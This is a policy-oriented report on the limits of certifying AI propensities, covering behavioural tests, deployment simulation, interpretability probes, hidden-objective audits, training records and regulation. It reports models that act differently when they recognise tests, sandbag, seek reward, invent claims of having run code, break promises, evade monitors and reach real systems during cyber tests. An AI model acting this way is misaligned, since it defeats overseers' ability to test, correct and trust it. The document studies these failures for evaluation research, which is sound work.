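A theorem from February 2026 covers the extreme case, in which test results cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one at all. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

- Testers see the model's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- Models can base their behaviour on clues that tend to accompany tests.
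- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation, whatever clues appear there, but differently somewhere else.

One of the two models, the steady model, behaves well everywhere, while the other, the switching model, behaves well only in the tested situations. A test produces a transcript of inputs and responses. For a given set of clues, the probability of any transcript is the probability that the testers supply those inputs, multiplied by the probability that the model gives those responses. The first probability is the same for both models because they take the same test, and the second is the same by the third assumption. Both models are therefore equally likely to produce any given transcript, and equally likely to get any given score that testers could calculate from the transcripts.

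If a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test gives the same test results as one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1. A regulator who began with a 10 per cent probability that the model changes its behaviour in this way would still have 10 per cent after a billion tests.

The proof is short because the third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof would work even for a model that had no evaluation awareness but went wrong in some situation nobody tried. Testers can narrow that kind of gap by sampling real use more widely. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with if every test comes with a clue that it is a test.

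Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. A steady agent avoids the lava either way, while a switching agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the steady agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the switching agent 0.008 per cent. In use, the steady agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the switching agent 48.4 per cent.

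To show that a language model can switch its behaviour too, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama-3 model on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print "REFUSE" when its instructions described an evaluation and "COMPLY" when they described deployment. On new prompts with the same two sets of instructions, it printed the right label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen only "REFUSE".

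The model's maker trained it to switch, and it printed labels instead of refusing or helping. The experiment therefore shows that a switching model can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

The switch also usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. The model printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9 per cent. Two-thirds of its answers contained neither label, and nearly all the rest were "REFUSE", even when the instructions described deployment. The model had evidently learned the original wording rather than the idea of an evaluation. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that good results under standard test instructions reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. The result also suggests that testers could expose a crude switch by varying their wording, although this might not work on a model that recognises tests by their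 meaning.

Tests still catch models that fail them, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that a well-behaved model must be deceptive. A switching model may just have learned to rely on some feature that the tests happen to share. Evidence from outside the tests, such as a model's internal activity, could separate two models that behave identically in them. The theorem does not give the probability that a particular model is a switching one. If a regulator has good grounds to put that probability at one in 100,000, test results that either kind of model would produce do not change it, and it might be low enough.

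The paper also limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

> largest difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × leak)

The difference is the largest gap between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action. The leak measures how much the information available to the model reveals about whether it is in a test or real use, assuming that both are equally likely. It runs from zero, when the information reveals nothing, to about 0.69, when the model can always tell. With no leak, behaviour must be the same in both. A leak of 0.005 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in 10,000, the leak would have to be at most five billionths, and it is hard to see how a tester could demonstrate that. But the formula does suggest making tests harder to tell from real use.

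### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation does this by replaying real conversations, so that the test resembles ordinary use. Its researchers pick random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after the user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the same graders check real conversations, so the company can compare its forecasts with what happened.

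The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations that came from business customers or third-party software built on the models, and conversations with attached files.

GPT-5.2 could barely tell the simulation from real use. When asked, it identified 5.12 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ones and nearly 100 per cent of those from conventional tests. The samples were large enough that the small difference between simulated and real conversations is unlikely to be chance. Still, the results are good evidence that a model like GPT-5.2 would have had few cues to make it behave differently in the simulation. A later model might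 notice more. For example, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and a new one might recognise that the style is not its own.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Before GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers registered forecasts of its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these after the release, using an improved simulation, but before they had seen the real rates. Across the GPT-5 models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

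When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 of the same 13 right. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they expect they can reduce. The simulation was better at detecting the behaviour than at predicting its rate. In a retrospective check, the automated audit would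 have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

Suppose a regulator had used these forecasts to check GPT-5.4 against a limit of one case of each behaviour per 10,000 replies. Judged against the published rates, it would have been right about 17 of the 20 behaviours. It would have wrongly passed the model on calculator hacking and on sexual content involving minors, and wrongly failed it for claiming to do work in the background. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast would also have given 17 correct judgements, with one wrong pass and two wrong failures. This is only one model and one limit, but it suggests that the forecasts were not yet accurate enough to decide close cases.

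### Rare, high-stakes and agentic behaviour

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A badly inclined model that does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of not doing so in a simulation of a million conversations, even if it never suspected a test. If the probability that the model is badly inclined were 10 per cent before the simulation, a clean result would lower it only to about 9.1 per cent, a reduction almost as small as in the earlier example. Testers could try to make such failures more common and then correct for this, but they would again risk missing some ways of failing.

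Old conversations may also lack the situations that matter most. If the new model will be the first to control a company's servers, replaying past ChatGPT conversations can't show what it would do with them. The non-identifiability theorem applies here too, because a replay covers only a finite set of situations. A model that misbehaved only when it had a certain powerful tool would look harmless in every conversation without that tool.

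Agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, is also harder to replay. The files and websites involved may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. They then showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated sessions. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model more information, including the original session and a copy of the code.

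That result is impressive for sessions in which the new model behaves much like the old one. But the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a substantially different path, as it might well do if it began to misbehave. The simulation could therefore be least realistic in the cases a regulator most wants to see. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside monitoring and adversarial audits.

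The method also leaves an outside verifier dependent on the developer, which holds the conversations. The researchers therefore tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data, and correctly indicated which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time. An outsider could use them as a rough check on a developer's figures, but probably not to catch a developer that understated a rate by half.

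## What a model's internals and training records can add

Two models that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside. A developer can record a model's internal activity, alter it and see how the behaviour changes, which weapons inspectors could not do with the Soviet or Iraqi leadership.

For a given set of instructions and tools, a model's weights determine its propensity over any mix of situations, so anyone with the weights could in principle inspect that propensity. But a large model has many billions of weights, and nobody can yet work out from them how it will behave without running it. White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, therefore lets an evaluator measure more things and try more experiments, but it doesn't let them read the propensity directly.

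### Reading a model's activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers known as activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these with a probe, a formula that combines them into one score:

> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each h is an activation, and each w is the weight that the probe gives it. To build a probe for deception, researchers record activations from replies they know to be honest or dishonest, and choose the weights so that the dishonest replies score higher. They can then use the probe to score replies whose honesty they don't know. But the probe may have learned the wrong pattern. If the dishonest examples were also longer, it might respond to length rather than dishonesty.

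A newer tool translates a model's activations into sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company had another Claude model use this tool to review transcripts that had already been flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won easily in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's translation of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

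The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The translation adds evidence that the model was making it up rather than confused. This is probably as close as a tester can get to answering the kind of question inspectors ask about intent.

In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled the situation well. Nobody mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. A regulator would want to know whether the model would have been as careful without that belief.

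Translations can be wrong, so researchers also need to check whether the activity they describe affects what the model does, which they can do by changing that activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Claude Fable 5. Probes found activity that seemed to represent the model's grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the model's behaviour changed and it earned lower scores, so it had evidently been using the information.

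### Suppressing signs of evaluation awareness

The same technique can help estimate how much a model's test results depend on its recognising the test. Angell and colleagues steered models towards harmful answers, and researchers can similarly steer a model away from the activity it shows in tests:

> new activity = old activity − strength × (average for tests − average for real use)

If misbehaviour rises, the ordinary test results may have been too favourable.

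Anthropic has run such experiments on several models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the company as finding "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The highest audit score for misbehaviour in any version of the experiment was about 2.6 out of 10, and misbehaviour stayed below the ordinary level of older models. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

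In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". But awareness seems to be influencing more of its models' choices. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model recognised a test and that this affected something it did, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

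Suppression experiments could supply that missing estimate, but interpreting them requires knowing how much awareness the suppression removed and whether it changed anything else. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary tests and 1.5 per cent of tests with its awareness suppressed. If suppression removed all awareness and changed nothing else, 1.5 per cent would be a fair estimate for similar situations in real use. If it removed only half, and misbehaviour rises steadily as awareness falls, the estimate should be 2 per cent.

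Suppressing a model's representation of being tested might also make it less alert to real manipulators, so some of the extra cooperation with misuse could be a side effect of the experiment. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a user was trying to talk the model into helping with an illegal marketplace, and a translation of the model's internal activity read "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The model seems to have represented the test and the manipulation together. Researchers can check for general disruption by subtracting a random pattern of the same size, but this would not separate the two ideas.

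### Audits of planted objectives

Supporters of the BWC protocol ran trial visits, which showed that visitors could enter a plant without learning its secrets. Nobody had hidden a weapons programme for the visitors to find, so the trials could not measure how often visits would detect one. AI researchers can run this kind of test by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who don't know the objective to find it.

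In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The result suggests that access helps, but one team without it is a poor comparison, and the successful teams might have found the objective from the training data alone.

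*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, gave less support to white-box tools. It used 56 versions of a Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

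With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It had another AI model write many openings for the target to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. None of the tools that used the model's internals did as well overall. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

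White-box tools did help with some targets. One model was biased against laws regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics raised the number of successes to eight by pointing to subjects such as AI governance, but the raw-text tool raised it to 15.

How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they trained a model on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When they trained it on examples of the behaviour and used the stronger method, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points to the rate for chat alone.

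Every model in this experiment had something to find, so the experiment did not measure false accusations against models with nothing to find. In a real audit, an investigator who made ten guesses about a model with one hidden behaviour would get at least nine wrong, and nobody would already know the right answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on capability tests. The team gave the three innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models.

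The probes did better than the other methods and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

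Training was more useful as a remedy. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was an unreliable way to identify those that were. An evaluator who only wants an accurate measure of capability could train every model this way without having to decide which ones are sandbagging. There is no equally simple remedy for a hidden propensity, because the evaluator would first have to know what behaviour to train away.

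### Whether natural objectives are easier to find

A hidden objective that develops by accident in ordinary training could be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's activity. An objective that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely.

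Detecting sandbagging in practice could also be easier. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers could underperform without reasoning about it, because their makers had trained them directly to do so. A model that worked out that it should sandbag might write down its reasons. The auditors also faced opponents who were trying to mislead them, as inspectors in Iraq did, whereas an honest developer would not fill its model with double negatives to confuse a probe.

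Success rates from these experiments are therefore rough guides to real audits. They also vary a lot between behaviours. With chat alone, the AuditBench investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 10 per cent chance of having each fault, and would never report either fault in a model without it. Failing to find the first fault lowers its probability to 0.7 per cent. For the second, the calculation is:

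> (0.10 × 47/64) ÷ (0.10 × 47/64 + 0.90) ≈ 0.075

The probability falls only to 7.5 per cent. For a natural objective that nobody has thought of, there is no detection rate to put in the formula. With present methods, a search that finds no hidden objective cannot establish that the model has none.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This "chain of thought" can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the final answer, and evaluators can read it without special tools.

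A test of Mythos 5.1 gives a rough idea of how much it helps a monitor to see a model's reasoning. Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 25 per cent of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and in 16 to 17 per cent when the monitor could. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest, and under these it wrote very little reasoning for the monitor to read.

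A model can also act on reasoning that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its training. The models wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The team also cites signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internals that it was aware of a grader without writing about it in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

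Written reasoning also becomes less trustworthy if training rewards a model for making it look good. According to *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, Anthropic accidentally penalised honest but messy reasoning while training Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Similarly, a model trained against a probe might keep the behaviour and lose only the activity that the probe detects.

Future models may not write out their reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports disagreement about whether models that reason entirely through internal activity will replace today's models. If they do, evaluators will lose written reasoning, one of their best sources of evidence. The institute identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track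 the properties that oversight depends on.

### How reward-seeking grew during one training run

Training records can help show how a model came to behave as it does, which the finished model does not show. They include the data, the tasks, the rules for scoring them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI used checkpoints to study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this tendency because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy the developer.

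Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty. A second set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same task. The documents had to cover the leadership too, because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted what the grader rewarded.

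In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The team compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint. At the late one, it multiplied them by almost 70:

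> (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 2.1
>
> (0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

A model that put its developer first would have done the opposite and kept its promise more often when the leadership wanted honesty. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a test of whether it would falsify a report.

The team repeated the experiment with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence over the model grew relative to that of users, the company's leadership and European law. The relative influence of the other three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents.

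As a further check, the team tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat at coding tests. In the main comparison, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood had independently got the impression that the first model had become more reward-seeking.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but other runs may differ. It does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Training a model on fictional documents could also change more than the intended belief. The method took a lot of adjustment to work, and the team warns that if the method found nothing in a new model, either the model might not be reward-seeking or the set-up might be poor.

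Even so, the study shows why training records could matter to a regulator. If a model's good behaviour depends increasingly on its prediction of what the grader will reward, its test scores could stay excellent while becoming a worse guide to how it behaves when unsupervised. Someone given only the finished model could not have seen this trend.

### Searching the logs

Logs from tests and training can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

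That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting material to share with the independent evaluation group METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training logs. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious.

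The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it could still have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs. An outsider's request for records had also helped uncover a mistake that the company's own search had missed.

A dishonest developer could delete records or supply those of a different model, much as Iraq handed over documents it had "recreated". Repeating a whole training run to check the records would be extremely expensive. An evaluator with the saved checkpoints could at least test whether their behavior matches the records.

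### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators have often had much less access. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) received ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This arrangement suited a quick study of capability but would not have allowed most of the experiments described above.

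*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case about its models' propensities using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator could hardly rely on evaluators whose findings the developer can suppress. The reviewers expected different terms in future, after Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators.

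Evaluators have already had deeper access in some cases. METR (2026) based its September observations about Mythos 5.2 on API access and some information from Anthropic. It refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at the company, which drew on "much more internal information".

The audit experiments suggest that permission to change a model may be more useful to an evaluator than permission to look inside it. The sandbagging auditors made progress when they could train the models, and the reward-seeking study needed both training and checkpoints. Control over the raw text that the model receives, which ordinary chat products don't offer, would also help, since the most effective AuditBench tool needed it.

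Developers have good reasons to hesitate before sharing a model's weights and training records with evaluators. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and every extra person with access makes theft more likely. Training records could reveal valuable methods to a competitor, and logs may contain customers' private information. An evaluator might also publish a detection method, and another developer might then train its models to evade it.

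In a compromise similar to managed access in chemical inspections, the evaluator could send experiments to the developer's own computers and receive only the results, so the weights would stay on those computers. This too would suit narrow questions better than open-ended ones, because an evaluator searching for an unknown objective can't say in advance which records or experiments will matter.

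## What can be certified in place of propensity

Nobody can yet show that a model will attempt something dangerous in fewer than one in a million customer tasks. A regulator can still certify other facts relevant to the danger, such as what the model can do, which tools it has and which tests its developer ran. Existing rules rely more on such facts than on propensity.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

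The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, very large-scale harms). In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for doing this. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support at the time, but Meta said it would not sign.

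The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on dangerous models. Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define tiers of risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable.

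A company could therefore satisfy Measure 4.1 without setting any propensity threshold. It would still have to describe the model's propensities in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten to consider as possible sources of risk:

- misalignment with what people intend
- misalignment with human values
- using capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive
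- making things up, spreading misinformation or obscuring sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness
- harmful pursuit of goals, resistance to having its goals changed, or seeking power
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

Most of these are broad families of behaviour, which a tester would have to turn into something countable. "Misalignment with human values" would be particularly hard to count because people disagree about values. Unreliable performance may be a lack of capability rather than a propensity.

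Developers also have to allow a safety margin. It must take account of likely improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone might get around. The Code does not set a size for the margin. Suppose a developer sets a tier at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 38 per cent. If outsiders have usually got 10 percentage points more out of the company's models than its own testers did, and new tools will probably add another 5 points before the next assessment, the figure to compare with the tier is:

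> 38 + 10 + 5 = 53 per cent

The developer should treat this model as having reached the tier. A margin for a propensity might have to be much wider. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was about 21 times too low. To guard against an error that large, a developer facing a limit of one in 10,000 would need a forecast below one in 210,000.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

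Before release, qualified outside evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff, unless the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for its quick study of Mythos 5.1. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get white-box access and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

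After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its least restricted one, including any written reasoning. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

An exemption weakens these duties. A company can skip outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which must score no higher on capability benchmarks than an already assessed model and have no *known* differences, in propensities or otherwise, that would foreseeably make it materially more dangerous. The company therefore has to measure capability but doesn't have to check for worrying changes in propensity. A small model that developed a harmful propensity in training might escape the evaluation that would have revealed it.

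The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers send it. Their reports must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five clean samples are consistent with misbehaviour in up to 45 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The samples are meant to help officials interpret the results, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Other outsiders may see much less. CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. Companies also set their own limits on acceptable risk, although fixing the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

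### The companies' frameworks

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start from capabilities. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used "critical capability levels". Even its levels for the danger that a model might work against people depended on whether the model could reason and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control.

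The frameworks differ more in how they handle a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Google DeepMind proposed monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI allowed several kinds of argument, including that the model reliably follows instructions or that people can oversee it well enough. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues in numbered claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

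The claim about undetected misalignment is largely about propensity. The company bases it on its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. That seems wiser than relying on a pass mark in a single test. But the supporting claims have grades such as "somewhat unlikely", so a regulator could not combine them into a rate to compare with a threshold.

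People can disagree even about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report, along with the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a certificate has to state which version the evaluator used.

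### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

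Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers, because a company may use the model internally long before releasing it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator inside the company can check this directly, without judging what the model tends to do. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells evaluation services and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the argument is good.

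Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the company they assess. But it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It would be odd for a chemical company to build up its own inspectorate this way, and a regulator would presumably want a say in choosing the evaluators.

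Anthropic's chief executive wants to make some of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and control of the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or testers they license would examine the most advanced models for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release and also its use or training inside the company.

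These principles would give evaluators access and give the government power to act on what they find. They would not make propensity easier to measure, and a judgement about loss of control would probably still depend on it.

The speed limit is easier to check. One version is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. To verify it, an evaluator needs the date training ended and records of how staff used the model afterwards. The evaluator doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour. However, people might disagree about which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

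### A capability ceiling

Evaluators certify a capability ceiling by trying hard to make a model do something dangerous and recording the best result. If a model cannot help anyone make nerve agent, its propensity to help hardly matters. The ceiling works like the tonnage thresholds in the chemical schedules, since both replace a question about purpose with a measurement.

Such a test needs far fewer runs than a propensity threshold, because the rates it measures are higher. Suppose the ceiling is a 20 per cent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 20 out of 200 chosen at random. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate on tasks of that kind, with the same methods, is below about 14 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that a model commits fewer than one violation in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

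The mix of customers' tasks also matters less for capability, because evaluators are looking for the most the model can do. They can choose the most favourable prompts and tools, and even retrain the model. In the sandbagging experiment, retraining restored both underperforming models to full performance.

But the result shows only that these evaluators could not get a higher score from the model with the time and tools they had. Someone with a better method might later succeed, and a model that deliberately underperforms could resist the methods they tried. So although a high score is good evidence of danger, the weight of a low score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to raise it.

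The ceiling must also cover the right abilities. A model could be poor at designing a weapon but good at persuading a laboratory to ship the materials. Testing the individual steps would miss this if nobody had counted persuasion as a step.

### Limits on deployment, affordances and permissions

A dangerous capability does less harm if the model has no opportunity to use it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore proposes controlling three things outside the model:

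- The deployment context is where a model works and what for. A model that summarises restaurant reviews needs less scrutiny than one that helps to run a power grid.
- Affordances are the tools and resources it can use, such as an email account.
- Permissions are what it may do with them, such as drafting emails but not sending them without a person's approval.

Apollo recommends giving a model only the permissions it needs for its task, and asking what each tool would make possible before connecting it. The company proposed this because it thought capability-based methods were not mature enough for systematic governance.

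An evaluator can check settings, access records and network connections, and can try forbidden actions to see whether the system blocks them. Controls checked this way can limit some kinds of harm whatever the model's propensity. If a bank stops a model's account from spending more than $2,000 a day, the model can lose at most $2,000 a day through that account, even if it attempts fraud in every task. But 500 customers with the same limit could lose $1 million a day between them, so a regulator also has to consider how many copies are in use.

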